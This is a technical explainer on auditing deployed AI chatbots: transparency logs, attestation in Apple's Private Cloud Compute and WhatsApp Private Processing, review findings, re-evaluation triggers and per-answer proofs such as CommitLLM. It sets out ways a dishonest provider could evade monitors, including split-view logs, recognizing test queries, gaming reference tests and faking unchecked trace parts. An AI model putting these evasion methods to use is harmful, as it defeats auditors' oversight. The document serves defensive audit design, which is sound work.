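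The chain also doesn't show which software produced a particular answer. WhatsApp's app connects directly to a protected machine and refuses any machine without a valid attestation, but most chatbot customers have no such connection.

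## Recording configuration changes in a public log

A signature on a manifest proves who issued it, but a provider can sign as many manifests as it likes. The bank behind BankGPT could sign one for its evaluator with a cautious system prompt, and another for customers in one region with a prompt that promotes the bank's own insurance. Both signatures would be valid, and the machines serving the evaluator and those customers could attest truthfully to what they had loaded. The evaluator and the customers would notice the difference only if they compared manifests, and they normally have no contact.

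With a transparency log, the bank enters every manifest in one public list, and customers' software rejects any manifest that isn't on it. The bank can still give some customers a different prompt, but it has to publish that prompt's digest where the evaluator can find it.

### How an append-only log works

Each log entry can contain the root of one manifest, a date and a product name. The log's operator builds a Merkle tree over the entries in the order they arrive. At regular intervals, the operator signs a tree head, which contains the number of entries, the tree's root and the time.

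An inclusion proof shows that one manifest is in the log. It consists of one neighboring digest for each level of the tree, and a log with 1,048,576 entries (2^20) has 20 levels:

20 hashes × 32 bytes = 640 bytes

The full list of digests would take about 34 megabytes. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries, without removing or changing any. Suppose the log grows from four entries to six, with digests e1 to e6:

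R4 = H(H(e1, e2), H(e3, e4))

R6 = H(R4, H(e5, e6))

Anyone who saved R4 needs only one more digest, H(e5, e6), to check R6. If the operator had changed the second entry in the meantime, the left subtree of the new tree would not hash to R4, and the check would fail. The proof needs more digests when the old size isn't a power of two, but for a log that has grown to 1,048,576 entries it never needs more than 21, or 672 bytes.

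Neither proof shows whether an entry is acceptable, so monitors have to judge that. A monitor is a person or program that reads every new entry and compares it with what it should be. BankGPT's evaluator could run one that raises an alarm whenever the bank logs a system prompt that isn't in the evaluation report. The bank should run one too, to spot entries that nobody there approved.

Some logs let a provider use an entry before monitors can see it. The operator of a log for website certificates can issue a signed promise to add a certificate later, and Apple gives logs in its certificate program up to 24 hours to add it. Under the same rule, a provider could serve a configuration for up to a day before monitors could see it. Customers' software can prevent this by requiring an inclusion proof instead of a promise, but each release then has to wait for the log's next tree head.

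### Split views and witnesses

In a split-view attack, a dishonest operator keeps two trees. It shows selected customers the one that contains the insurance prompt and shows monitors the one without it. Each tree grows consistently, so every inclusion proof and consistency proof is valid. Apple's certificate program forbids split views, but someone still has to detect them.

The two trees have different roots, so anyone who obtains tree heads from both can expose the operator. Two signed heads with the same number of entries and different roots prove the fraud.

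Witnesses, which are organizations independent of the operator, do this comparison routinely. Each witness keeps the last tree head it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. An honest witness that has signed a head from the tree with the insurance prompt will therefore never sign one from the tree without it. Customers' software and monitors accept a tree head only if enough witnesses have signed it.

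How many are enough depends on how many might be dishonest. Suppose there are n witnesses, a tree head needs k signatures, and f of the witnesses are willing to sign both trees. Each of the n − f honest witnesses supports only one tree, so the two trees can collect at most (n − f) + 2f = n + f signatures between them. They need 2k, so a split view is impossible if

2k > n + f

With five witnesses and a threshold of three, a single dishonest witness is enough for a split view, because the four honest ones can divide two and two. With a threshold of four, three witnesses would have to be dishonest, but the log can't publish a usable tree head when two witnesses are offline.

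### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple built a log into Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple says in *Private Cloud Compute*, the post that introduced the system, that its privacy guarantees should be technically enforceable. A user's device therefore encrypts each request so that only machines that attest to software listed in the log can decrypt it.

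Apple promised to publish every production software image, including the operating system, applications and relevant executables, according to a copy of the announcement on the forum of ComputerBase, a German technology site. Apple has until 90 days after the log entry or until a relevant software update is available, whichever comes first. Outsiders can therefore see at once that a new release exists, but may have to wait up to three months to inspect it.

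Apple also supplies tools for the inspection. Its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* explains that researchers can list the releases, verify the log's consistency, download each release's binaries and start a release in a virtual machine on their own Mac. SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection* reports that Apple has published source code for the software that enforces the log check on users' devices. This is useful because the whole scheme depends on that check.

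Anyone auditing the system's answers also needs to know whether the log covers models, prompts and settings. Apple's promise covers software images but does not mention weights or prompts. The research tools run demonstration models, so a researcher who starts a release may not be testing the model that users get.

A published image may also not fix everything that shapes an answer. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, lists the chapters of Apple's security guide after an update in July 2026. One covers how Apple layers the software to make all components transparent, and another covers properties that Apple can configure at runtime and assets that it delivers from the cloud. These properties and assets affect how a machine behaves after it has started. The guide documents what each machine's attestation contains, and an evaluator should treat any model, prompt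 or setting as unbound if the attestation has no logged digest for it.

### Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp

Meta gives more detail about what it logs. When a WhatsApp user asks for a summary of unread messages, the request goes through these steps:

1. The app obtains an anonymous credential, which shows that a request comes from a genuine copy of WhatsApp without identifying the user.
2. The app connects through a relay run by another company, Fastly, which hides the user's internet address from Meta. Meta's load balancer then picks a machine without knowing who the user is.
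3. This machine, called the orchestrator, runs in a trusted execution environment. The app checks its attestation and log evidence, and only then sends the messages, in a form that only the app and the orchestrator can decrypt.
4. The orchestrator checks the machines that run the language models in the same way and sends them the messages. In the version that outside reviewers examined in 2025, one model wrote the summary and another checked that it met Meta's standards.
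5. The orchestrator returns the summary, and the machines keep no copy of the messages.

The anonymous routing makes it harder to give selected users a different configuration, because Meta can't tell whose request it is sending to which machine. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Privacy Assessment*, NCC Group's full review of the service, found that in an early version the app fetched the encryption key for Meta's gateway from Meta. Meta could have given one group of users a distinctive key configuration and recognized their requests by it. The app now gets a signed copy from Fastly, so Meta can no longer choose which users receive which key configuration.

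Meta sends the digest of each artifact to a log run by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. The log has twelve namespaces, which are separate sections for different kinds of artifact.

| Part of the service | Artifacts with their own namespace |
|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Machine image, container, system prompts, thresholds for integrity checks, integrity database, list of trending topics |
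| Predictor, which runs the language model | Machine image, container, language model, stored GPU kernels |
| Shared | Certificates of authorized processors, revocation list |

This is a good example for other providers because prompts and safety thresholds have their own entries. Temperature and the other decoding parameters have no namespace, so the log binds them only if they are part of something that has one, such as the container's configuration.

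Meta also has a good reason to log its processors. Any genuine AMD processor of the right type can sign an attestation, so an attacker could extract the key from a chip bought elsewhere and use it to impersonate one of Meta's machines. Bakos Lang and colleagues note that academics have extracted such a key at low cost. The log lets outsiders check Meta's processors against known stolen keys, although they can't tell from a certificate whether someone has tampered with the chip.

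Before it sends any messages, the app verifies the processor's signature, using an AMD root key built into the app. It also checks that the attestation contains the random value it has just sent and the key for this connection. For each artifact that its policy requires, the app then checks that:

- Cloudflare signed the digest with a key that the app trusts
- the digest comes from a namespace allowed for this kind of machine
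- the signature is recent enough for this kind of artifact
- the artifact is not on a valid revocation list

If a check fails, the app closes the connection. The app sends the orchestrator the current time, the oldest processor software it accepts and the log keys it trusts. The orchestrator combines these with its own rules and applies the stricter version when it checks the other machines, so an outdated orchestrator can't weaken the user's requirements.

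### The cost of a log without a Merkle tree

A footnote in Meta's white paper states that Cloudflare's log is a simple log maintained by a third party, not a Merkle tree. Cloudflare numbers, timestamps and signs each update. Meta's "transparency proof" is therefore Cloudflare's signed statement that it logged the digest. Bakos Lang and colleagues found it slightly misleading that some of Meta's documents called this an inclusion proof, because the app doesn't recompute a root and compare it with a published one. The app can't confirm that the digest is in the list researchers see.

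Hess and colleagues explain in finding 27 that nothing links one update to the next. Cloudflare could therefore show one researcher digest D_A for update X and later show another researcher digest D_B for the same update. The researchers would have to compare their records of every update to find the mismatch. If Cloudflare and Meta colluded, they could rewrite the log's history even if both had been honest until then.

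Meta publishes its revocation list every three hours, but the digests of a year's 2,920 updates would take up less than 100 kilobytes. The difficulty is that both researchers need complete records, and somebody must have saved the original version before the change. For the same reason, an outside witness would have to store the entire history, whereas with a Merkle log it needs only the last tree head.

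Hess and colleagues suggest a simple repair, which is to include the previous digest in each new one:

D_(X+1) = H(D_X, T_(X+1))

Here D_X is the log's digest after update X, and T_(X+1) is the artifact in the next update. Two researchers with the same current digest know they have the same history. The reviewers recommend a Merkle tree for the long term, because proving that an old entry belongs to a chain like this requires going through every later entry.

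WhatsApp and Cloudflare already do something similar for the public keys that protect users' chats. WhatsApp keeps these keys in a directory structured as a hash tree. Meunier and Galicer explain in *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages* that each update to the directory contains a counter, the previous root and the new root. Cloudflare checks that the updates are consecutive and signs them, then separately verifies that each new tree is a valid extension of the last. The log of AI artifacts could presumably use the same method.

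Finding 27 is unresolved. The reviewers rated it informational because collusion between Meta and Cloudflare was outside their scope. Meta replied that an attack would need both companies, and that future versions would replace trust in a third party with cryptographic verification. The footnote was still in the white paper in October 2026.

The present log is a reasonable defense against a rogue Meta engineer, who would need Cloudflare's signature and would leave a record. It is weaker when Meta itself is the suspect in an audit. Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that Cloudflare and Fastly have contracts with Meta, not with WhatsApp's users, so the users ultimately rely on the two contractors' fear of damaging their reputations.

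### Checks that the software skipped

Most of the log-related flaws that the two reviews found were in the software meant to check the log, not in the log itself. The reviewers tested pre-launch versions.

| Finding | Flaw | Rating | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hess and colleagues, 20 | Software ignored an entry's namespace | High | Resolved |
| Hess and colleagues, 21 | Log entries never expired | Informational | Resolved |
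| Hess and colleagues, 23 | A failed check did not stop the service | Low | Resolved |
| Hess and colleagues, 27 | The log's history depends on Cloudflare's honesty | Informational | Unresolved |
| Bakos Lang and colleagues | Software ignored the date of a log entry | Medium | Fixed |
| Bakos Lang and colleagues | Software accepted machines that sent no log evidence | Low | Fixed |
| Bakos Lang and colleagues | Software ignored an entry's namespace | Low | Fixed |

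Besides letting requests reach the wrong kind of machine, the missing namespace check could have defeated the log's purpose. Meta also had test logs, which few people watched and which had weak access controls. In finding 20, Hess and colleagues describe how an engineer could have entered a malicious machine image in a test log. WhatsApp's app would have accepted the entry as if it came from the main log, and a machine running that image could then have recorded users' messages. The reviewers also wanted the app to be able to request one specific type of machine, but the fix they checked did not include this.

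Finding 23 came from a mistake in the startup settings, which made the check of the models and prompts run before the main service but didn't make the service depend on the result. When the reviewers altered an artifact so that its digest no longer matched, the check reported an error, but the service started anyway. A user could not have detected this. Meta's repair worked when the reviewers tested it.

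NCC Group's team found an even simpler way around the log. The app verified log evidence if a machine supplied it, but otherwise skipped the check and continued. An attacker could therefore have run a modified machine image by leaving the evidence out. A comment in the code already marked this exception for removal. The team rated the impact high but the overall risk low because it considered the flaw hard to exploit.

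Mistakes like these are easy to miss because everything works normally as long as the evidence is valid. Hess and colleagues recommend testing with deliberately invalid evidence. An evaluator could ask any provider to show that its software rejects evidence when the log entry is missing, expired, from the wrong namespace or for an altered prompt.

### Who reads the log

A log exposes a change only if someone checks the log. Hess and colleagues used a standard they call "eventual transparency", which permits malicious code to be present as long as someone is likely to discover it eventually. That may be enough to deter an engineer who fears being caught, but it is less help to a BankGPT customer who has already taken out an unsuitable mortgage by the time a monitor notices the new prompt.

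The provider can speed up discovery. Hess and colleagues asked Meta to commit to a maximum delay between logging a machine image and releasing it. They suggested that if a confidential security fix prevents a timely release, Meta should have an independent reviewer examine the change and publicly report the result. They also called for public tools that automatically collect, verify and archive what appears in the log. Without an archive, a researcher who becomes suspicious a year later may have the digest of an old version but no copy to examine. Bakos Lang and colleagues suggested depositing secret prompts and models with a third party.

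Users' devices can also supply evidence. Apple's guide covers a report of the transparency data stored on a user's device, and Meta's white paper describes transparency reports in WhatsApp. If enough users compare these records with the public log, they can detect an entry that the operator showed only to some of them.

The log also doesn't show whether a change was harmful. A typo correction and a complete rewrite both appear as one new digest, so someone has to read the new text and test it to find out whether the evaluator's conclusion still applies.

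A log also doesn't prevent a provider from giving different customers different configurations, as long as it logs them all. The bank could log both the cautious prompt and the insurance prompt, mark both as current and send the second only to customers in one region. Every customer's software would find a valid entry. Monitors would see that two prompts were in use, but not who received which. As with feature flags, the bank could log the rule that assigns customers to prompts. It could also allow only one current manifest at a time, but then it couldn't test a new prompt on a small share of customers before giving it to everyone.

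## Keeping a commitment valid when the configuration changes often

A provider that edits its prompts every week can log each new digest within minutes, but two problems remain, and they need separate solutions. Customers' software has to get an up-to-date list of valid configurations quickly, or it may accept a server that is still using a prompt the provider withdrew yesterday. Someone also has to decide whether last spring's evaluation still applies to the current configurations, and faster publishing doesn't help with that decision.

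### Separate commitments for parts that change often

The bank behind BankGPT can split its manifest into a stable root S, for parts such as the weights and tokenizer, and a volatile root V, for the prompts, decoding parameters and classifier cutoff. It might make its signature on S valid for six months and its signature on V valid for a day. When the bank edits a prompt, it then only has to issue a new volatile record.

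Splitting the manifest creates a new risk, because the bank could combine an old prompt with a new model that nobody has tested with it. To prevent this, each volatile record should include the stable root it belongs to:

record = Sign(V, S, start, end)

Meta splits its commitments much further, giving each type of artifact its own log entries and expiry period. If two models, three machine images and four prompts are unexpired at the same time, they can be combined in 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 ways. The validity checks that Meta lists apply to each artifact separately, so all 24 combinations could pass even if an evaluator had tested only one.

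When a prompt changes in FlashProve-Next, the provider only has to replace C_cfg, the commitment to the volatile configuration, and this is quick. In the first version, however, the provider must also rerun the setup proof, which shows that the committed weights and tables are well formed. Song timed this proof for Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters. It took about an hour (3,624 seconds) on a consumer graphics card, and checking it took another minute on an ordinary processor.

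The setup proof's conclusions about the weights do not depend on the prompt. The provider apparently has to repeat the proof for each new prompt because it opens the weight commitments from inside model_id, which changes with the prompt. Song leaves incremental certificates, which could avoid the repetition, to a later version.

An hour is tolerable for a weekly edit to a small model. But if the work grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a 600-billion-parameter model would need about 1,000 hours on the same card for each new prompt. A large provider has faster hardware and more machines, but it would not want to run this step during an emergency fix.

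An incremental certificate would also help evaluators. The weight commitments are hidden inside model_id, so outsiders can't tell from a new identifier whether the provider changed its prompt or its weights. If the certificate proved that the weights were unchanged, an evaluator could focus on the effect of the new prompt.

### Expiry and revocation

The log's signature on an old configuration remains genuine after the provider replaces that configuration. If customers' software doesn't check dates, a server can go back to the old version without a new log entry.

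Hess and colleagues found this weakness in WhatsApp's Private Processing before launch (finding 21). In their scenario, independent researchers publish a flaw in a machine image, and Meta fixes it and logs the new version. A malicious engineer then starts a machine with the old image and redirects users to it. The users' apps accept the machine because the old image has a real log entry. A bank could similarly log a strict prompt for its evaluator and later return to last year's looser one.

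The reviewers suggested that, in the short term, Meta could number its images and build a minimum version number into each app. In the long term, it could make log entries expire after 24 hours and republish every current artifact daily. A minimum version number blocks older versions completely, but the minimum only rises when users update their apps. It also makes a bad release harder to undo, because the operator has to republish the old content under a new number.

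Meta instead gave each type of artifact a fixed expiry period, which was enough for the reviewers to mark the finding as resolved. Machine images expire after three weeks, although the reviewers advised shorter periods wherever possible. Meta's white paper explains that the periods follow the release schedule, so machine images, which are updated weekly, stay valid for weeks, while models, which change irregularly, stay valid for months. Each protected machine gets an authenticated time from the network when it starts, then counts with a processor clock that the host computer can't influence. Otherwise, a dishonest host could keep an expired image in use by turning back the clock.

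Waiting weeks for a harmful prompt to expire would be too slow, so Meta also maintains a revocation list for all types of artifact. It publishes a new list every three hours, and each list's signature is valid for 24 hours. Each machine sends a list with its attestation.

Suppose Meta publishes a list of withdrawn prompts at noon on Monday, with a signature valid until noon on Tuesday, and then withdraws a prompt at 12:05. The 3 p.m. list includes that prompt, but a dishonest host could keep giving its machine the noon list, so apps would accept the prompt for almost 24 hours after its withdrawal. If Meta had withdrawn the prompt at 2:55 p.m., apps would accept it for about 21 hours.

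| Situation | How long apps could accept the withdrawn prompt |
|---|---|
| Machines use every new list immediately | Up to 3 hours |
| Machines refresh their list once a day | Up to 24 hours |
| A dishonest host withholds new lists | 21 to 24 hours |
| Meta never puts the prompt on a list | Until the prompt's log entry expires |

The second row may be the normal case, since Meta's white paper describes a daily refresh. Connections already open can last somewhat longer, because the app makes its checks when it connects.

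The last row matters most if the provider is the suspect, because a provider that wants to keep using a prompt won't revoke it. Meta has an expiry policy for every type of artifact but gives no figure for prompts. If prompts lasted as long as machine images, a retired prompt could remain usable for up to three weeks.

Shorter lifetimes reduce these delays but make the service more fragile. Meta can currently fail to publish seven lists in a row before the last good one expires and apps begin to refuse connections. With six-hour signatures, it could miss only one. For prompts, the reviewers' 24-hour log entries seem a reasonable compromise. The provider could withdraw a prompt by not renewing it, and a provider that secretly kept using an old prompt would have to create a visible log entry every day.

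### Settings that change while a machine is running

Some settings take effect without a restart, so a check at startup doesn't cover them. According to the contents list captured by ConductAtlas, Apple's guide to Private Cloud Compute has a chapter on such settings and an appendix on the programs that use them. An evaluator can use the appendix to see which parts of the system a setting could affect. The July 2026 update added these entries to the list, but ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) describes the update as fuller documentation of the existing design, so Apple may have had the settings for some time.

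When Apple introduced the system, it stated that it must be possible to "constrain and analyze" every component critical to the system's privacy guarantees. An audit of the answers would need the same standard for every setting that can change an answer. Apple would publish the permitted values for those settings, and the machines would reject all others.

Hardware can keep a record of changes made after startup. Intel's technology for protected machines, called TDX, has four append-only registers for this purpose, as zkSecurity's *phala dstack* explains in a description of one system built on TDX. In simplified form, each change updates a register like this:

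R_new = H(R_old, d)

Here d is the digest of the new setting. Suppose a machine starts with BankGPT's cautious prompt, switches to the insurance prompt for an hour and switches back. It now has the same settings as a machine that never switched, but its register has a different value. An auditor with the list of changes can recompute that value and confirm that the list is complete. This works only if the machine's software records each new setting before using it, so the evaluator has to review that code too.

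Restarting software often is a simpler precaution. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that the system's new machines in Google Cloud replace shared inference software after a short lifetime. Apple does this to protect users' data, but it would also limit how long a program could keep using an old setting in memory, as long as the new copy reads its settings afresh.

### Deciding whether the old audit still applies

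These mechanisms can ensure that customers use a current configuration, but not that anyone has evaluated it. Regulations often require a new evaluation after a "material change" or "substantial modification" without defining either by how the system's behavior changes. Abraham and Bucknall note that the European Commission's guidelines include an indicative threshold for substantial modification, but it is measured in computing power and applies mainly to fine-tuning. A prompt edit can change the answers substantially while using almost no computing power.

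Re-evaluating every change is the most cautious policy, but it isn't practical when a review takes people weeks. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If the bank edits its prompt weekly and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year of harmless edits is 1 − 0.95^52, or about 93%. A provider can also reword a bad prompt slightly and retest it until it passes by chance, so the evaluator should count failed attempts as well as passes.

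With pre-approval, the evaluator tests a set of alternative configurations in advance and signs a Merkle root over them. The provider can then switch among them without further permission. Five prompts, three classifier cutoffs and four positions of an emergency switch give 60 configurations, which is manageable for automated tests. A change that nobody anticipated still needs a new evaluation.

Numerical settings can be easier to pre-approve than text. Suppose an output filter blocks every draft that scores above a cutoff. Raising the cutoff can only let more drafts through, so the unsafe-answer rate is highest at the top of the permitted range. The evaluator only needs to test the top of the range for safety and the bottom for unnecessary blocking. This reasoning fails if a blocked draft causes the model to try again. It also doesn't apply to temperature, because the unsafe-answer rate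 may not rise steadily with it.

Triggers are a compromise between testing everything and predicting every change. Abraham and Bucknall propose three, each with its own obligation.

| Trigger | What activates it | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on fixed safety tests, or a new dangerous capability | Carry out a full re-evaluation, and possibly have the system's status under the EU's AI Act reconsidered |
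| Behavioral drift | A large enough change in answers to a big set of prompts, for example in how often they follow a required format | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to a part such as a system prompt, classifier, retrieval system, routing policy or tokenizer | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

They give numerical thresholds only as examples and don't specify which behaviors should count. Three possible edits to BankGPT show how much these choices matter.

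The first edit updates the date in the system prompt. Under a literal reading, this would activate the component trigger every midnight and add 365 useless entries a year to the log. If the bank has committed to a rule for the date field instead of a fixed value, only a change to the rule needs to activate the trigger.

The second edit loosens a refusal rule. BankGPT's old prompt prohibits advice on borrowing against a pension, and the new one allows it "where appropriate". The component trigger applies, but it requires only disclosure, not a new evaluation. If the safety tests contain 1,000 questions, ten of them about pensions, and BankGPT now answers all ten, the overall refusal rate falls by one percentage point while the rate for pensions falls from 100% to zero. A two-point threshold on the overall rate would miss this, so the capability trigger needs a threshold for each category.

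The third edit raises the output classifier's cutoff. The capability trigger can detect this only if the tests run on the whole product, because the model without its filter behaves as before. Abraham and Bucknall include classifiers among the components, and a regulator adopting the scheme should state that a new cutoff counts as a change to the classifier. Lowering the cutoff also changes refusals, so a bank that tightened its filter during an attack might have to run a full re-evaluation. The rules should let the bank tighten the filter immediately and assess the effect on ordinary customers afterward.

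Small changes can also add up. If each edit raises the unsafe-answer rate by 0.3 points and the threshold is 0.5 points, no single edit activates the capability trigger, but ten edits raise the rate by 3 points. Tests should therefore compare each new version with the one the evaluator audited, not with the previous version.

Abraham and Bucknall warn that providers might optimize for the reference tests while their systems change in other ways. They suggest rotating the tests or giving qualified outsiders private ones, which would reduce the problem but not eliminate it. Outsiders would also need permission to test. Six of the nine developers in their scorecard have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be used to restrict it, so the proposal includes legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest.

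The component trigger is the natural starting point because it is the only one that doesn't require measuring behavior. A provider could log each edit before deploying it, then check whether the edit is within the pre-approved set. If it isn't, the provider would run the capability tests before release. The evaluator could then either sign a short statement that the old conclusion covers the new volatile root or require a full review. Without such a statement, customers would know that the configuration is published but not whether anyone has evaluated it.

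### Several configurations at once

Even a simple update temporarily leaves two configurations running at once. Meta starts new machines with the new software, directs new traffic to them and then shuts down the old ones. During this overlap, a log that named only one current configuration would be wrong about some of the traffic.

A staged rollout deliberately runs two configurations at once. Suppose 95% of BankGPT's customers get the old prompt, which has an unsafe-answer rate of 2%, and 5% get a new prompt with a rate of 12%. The average is 2.5%, which satisfies a limit of 3% even though the new prompt's rate is four times the limit. An audit should therefore apply the limit to each configuration in use.

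Monitors may also miss a small trial. If the bank assigns each request at random and 1% go to the new prompt, a monitor that sends 100 requests has a 63% chance of reaching it. If the bank assigns customers permanently, a monitor with one account has a 1% chance, however many requests it sends. The log should therefore list every active configuration and its intended share of traffic, as well as the assignment rule. For an A/B test, which compares two versions on separate groups of customers, the log should also include an end date so that the weaker version doesn't stay in use indefinitely.

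A model provider may have thousands of business customers who each write their own prompts, and it can't publish those prompts or promise that they won't change. It can commit to the parts it controls, and each business can commit to the prompt it adds. The bank's manifest would then include BankGPT's prompt and the provider's configuration identifier. An evaluation of the provider's default setup doesn't automatically cover BankGPT, since the bank's instructions may override some default behavior.

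If the bank itself tailored prompts to 10,000 corporate clients, it could put the prompts' salted digests in a Merkle tree and log only the root. Each client could check its own prompt with 14 neighboring digests, or 448 bytes, without seeing any other client's prompt. Each client should have one fixed position in the tree, so that the bank can't include two prompts for the same client and choose between them later.

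Emergency patches are the hardest case for any rule that requires testing before release. If someone discovers a phrase that makes BankGPT reveal other customers' data, waiting a week for an evaluation would leave those customers exposed. The bank should be able to log a fix and deploy it immediately, but the fix should expire after perhaps three days unless it has passed the tests. If it fails, the bank can use an emergency setting that the evaluator has already tested, such as turning off access to customer records, until it has a better fix. It shouldn't return to the vulnerable version in the meantime.

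A digest can go into the log immediately even when the details of a fix have to stay secret. Meta, for example, delays the release of artifacts that contain other companies' undisclosed security fixes, typically for up to 90 days.

An emergency procedure also gives the bank an obvious way to avoid scrutiny. Ojewale and colleagues want an organization to record approvals and waivers, with their reasons and scope, as well as technical changes. For each emergency patch, the bank should record who authorized it and why the normal tests couldn't wait. A public count of these patches would show whether the bank was using the procedure for routine edits.

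### Monitoring behavior instead

One objection to all this administration is that users care about answers rather than digests, so an evaluator could ignore the configuration and test the live service every day. The provider could then make harmless edits without having to justify them. Daily tests could also catch bugs like the one in Claude Code, where the provider deployed exactly the code it intended to. The provider would have to do little more than permit the tests.

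Monitoring is necessary for these reasons, but it is poor at detecting rare failures. To be 95% confident that unsafe answers occur less than once in 10,000 requests, a monitor needs about 30,000 test requests without a failure, which would take a month at 1,000 requests a day. If the provider changes its prompt every week, each version gets only 7,000 test requests, and combining results across weeks provides little evidence about the latest version.

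A commitment makes those samples usable. If the monitor has good evidence that the configuration stayed the same all month, it can treat the 30,000 requests as one test. When the log records a change, the monitor knows when to start a new sample and which component to focus on. It can also run more tests for the risks that component affects, for example by asking more pension questions after an edit to the pension rule.

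Monitoring is also little help in a dispute over one past answer, such as the unsuitable mortgage advice, because later testing can't recover the prompt and settings behind that answer if nobody recorded them. Like other audits that rely on test queries, monitoring fails if the provider can recognize the monitor's requests.

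## Checking that a response came from the committed configuration

The public log lists configurations but not answers, so it can't settle the dispute over BankGPT's mortgage advice. Response binding requires the bank to produce evidence about each answer at the time it gives it. The bank can do this in three ways that let others check the evidence.

With attested hardware, the protected machine signs a digest of the request, the response and the manifest's root, using a key that never leaves the machine. This method adds the least overhead and is the only one that easily covers filters and serving code as well as the model. Song cites measurements on an NVIDIA H100 in which protection reduced throughput by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with a single request.

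With trace opening, the provider records the model's intermediate results (the trace), returns the answer with a commitment to the trace, and reveals parts of the trace if someone challenges the answer. With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider keeps the trace secret and proves that it fits the committed configuration.

| Method | What the verifier has to trust | Who can verify | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
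| Attested hardware | The chip vendor, the machine's physical security and the review of its code | Anyone with the vendor's public key | Special hardware |
| Trace opening | The commitment, and that the provider could not predict the challenge | Usually someone who has the weights | Storing traces until the deadline for challenges |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics of the proof system and the program that checks proofs | Anyone with the published commitment | Tens to about a thousand times the original computation |

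### CommitLLM: opening a trace on request

LambdaClass designed CommitLLM for models with public weights. It has four steps.

1. Setup. From the public model, the verifier makes a key that includes the Merkle root of the weights and some secret random numbers.
2. Receipt. The provider runs the model normally and keeps its intermediate results. With the answer it returns a receipt that commits to them and to the manifest.
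3. Challenge. The verifier picks some of the answer's tokens and some of the model's layers, which are the successive stages of its computation. The provider has to reveal the recorded values for them.
4. Verification. The verifier checks the revealed values against the receipt and the public weights, and confirms that the committed decoding rule would have chosen the tokens in the answer. This requires only an ordinary processor.

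Most of a model's work consists of multiplying matrices of weights by lists of numbers. To avoid repeating all these products, the verifier uses a randomized test that the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. Suppose the weight matrix W has the rows (2, 1) and (3, 4), the input is x = (5, 6), and the provider reports the product y = Wx = (16, 39). During setup, the verifier picked the secret numbers r = (7, 2) and multiplied them by the matrix:

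v = rW = (7×2 + 2×3, 7×1 + 2×4) = (20, 15)

Now the verifier only has to compare two sums:

v · x = 20×5 + 15×6 = 190

r · y = 7×16 + 2×39 = 190

If the provider had reported (16, 40), the second sum would have been 192. A provider that knew r could report the wrong result (18, 32), which also gives 190, so r has to stay secret. If the verifier picks r at random and does the arithmetic modulo a large prime p, a wrong result passes with probability 1/p.

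For a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, the full product takes about 67 million multiplications, while the test takes 16,384. The verifier computes v only once. But Lim and Yong point out that an auditor can't compute v from a commitment to secret weights. For a closed model, an evaluator with confidential access to the weights would have to make the key.

The tested models use 8-bit integers for these products, so the verifier can require exact results. Attention, the step in which the model draws on earlier tokens, runs in 16-bit floating point, where the order of addition affects the result. In one common 16-bit format, (2048 + 1) + 1 equals 2048, because the format can't represent 2049 and rounds it down, but 2048 + (1 + 1) equals 2050. GPUs don't always add in the same order, so the verifier recomputes the attention step and accepts small differences. With more than 1,000 tokens of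 context, the largest difference was 8 steps on the 8-bit scale for Qwen2.5-7B and 9 for Llama-3.1-8B, and more than 99.8% of values were within one step. Accepting such differences also lets a dishonest provider alter attention results by the same amount.

Recording the trace slows generation by 12–14%. This excludes the larger overhead of completing the commitment, which LambdaClass measures separately and hopes to move into the background. For Llama 70B, verification takes about 1.3 milliseconds per challenged token in a routine audit of ten layers and about 10 milliseconds per token in a full audit, so a full audit of a 500-token answer would take about five seconds. The model has 80 layers, so a routine audit that picks ten at random has a one-in-eight chance of including a particular faulty layer. The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems lists Llama 70B among the models measured,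 but the attention results above come only from the two smaller models.

The provider also has to store each trace until the deadline for challenges passes. A mortgage customer may not discover a problem for months, and by then the provider might have deleted the trace, leaving the customer with a receipt that nobody can check.

### Why the challenge has to come after the commitment

A provider that knows which parts of a trace the verifier will check can compute those parts honestly and invent the rest. Lim and Yong measured how easily a provider can do this when a program derives the selection from the provider's own commitment. The provider invents part of the trace, commits to it, sees which parts it would have to prove, and starts again if they include an invented part. With GPT-2, a small model from 2019, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. Even if a random selection had a 99.9% chance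 of catching the invented part, the provider would need only about 1,000 attempts, or 12.5 seconds.

FlashProve-Next can use either of two remedies. The first is to have an outside party supply an unpredictable number after the provider has committed. Lim and Yong add that the auditor must accept only one commitment per request, since a provider could otherwise register many and choose among them later. The second is to check so many parts that even an enormous number of attempts would fail.

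### FlashProve-Next: checking a hidden trace at random

FlashProve-Next is meant for closed models, whose provider can't reveal traces. Song checks randomly chosen parts of the trace inside a zero-knowledge proof.

1. While the model answers, added code copies the inputs and outputs of every matrix product and attention step without changing them. The provider can keep its usual number formats and most of its optimizations.
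2. After the answer is complete, a background program commits to the trace with a salted Merkle tree.
3. A hash of this commitment, the request and the visible response determines which blocks the proof will check. A block is one small piece of the computation, such as a matrix product for one token. Because the response is part of the hash, the provider can't change it after seeing the selection.
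4. For each selected block, the proof recomputes the output from the recorded input and the committed weights, and shows that the recorded output is close enough. It also checks randomly chosen tokens against the committed sampling rule.
5. The customer verifies the proof, which doesn't reveal the trace or even which blocks it checked.

Each request contains a new random number from the customer, so the provider can't reuse an old answer with its old proof.

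Since each check starts from the block's recorded input, rounding errors from earlier blocks don't accumulate. Song derives the tolerance from a rounding contract, which specifies the largest error for each operation in a given number format. For example, storing a number in the 16-bit format bf16 changes it by at most 1/256 of its value, or about 0.4 for a value near 100. In 392,928 blocks from honest runs of two small models, no error exceeded the tolerance. In simulated cheating that stored the same weights in 8 bits, the errors were typically 55 to 312 times the tolerance.

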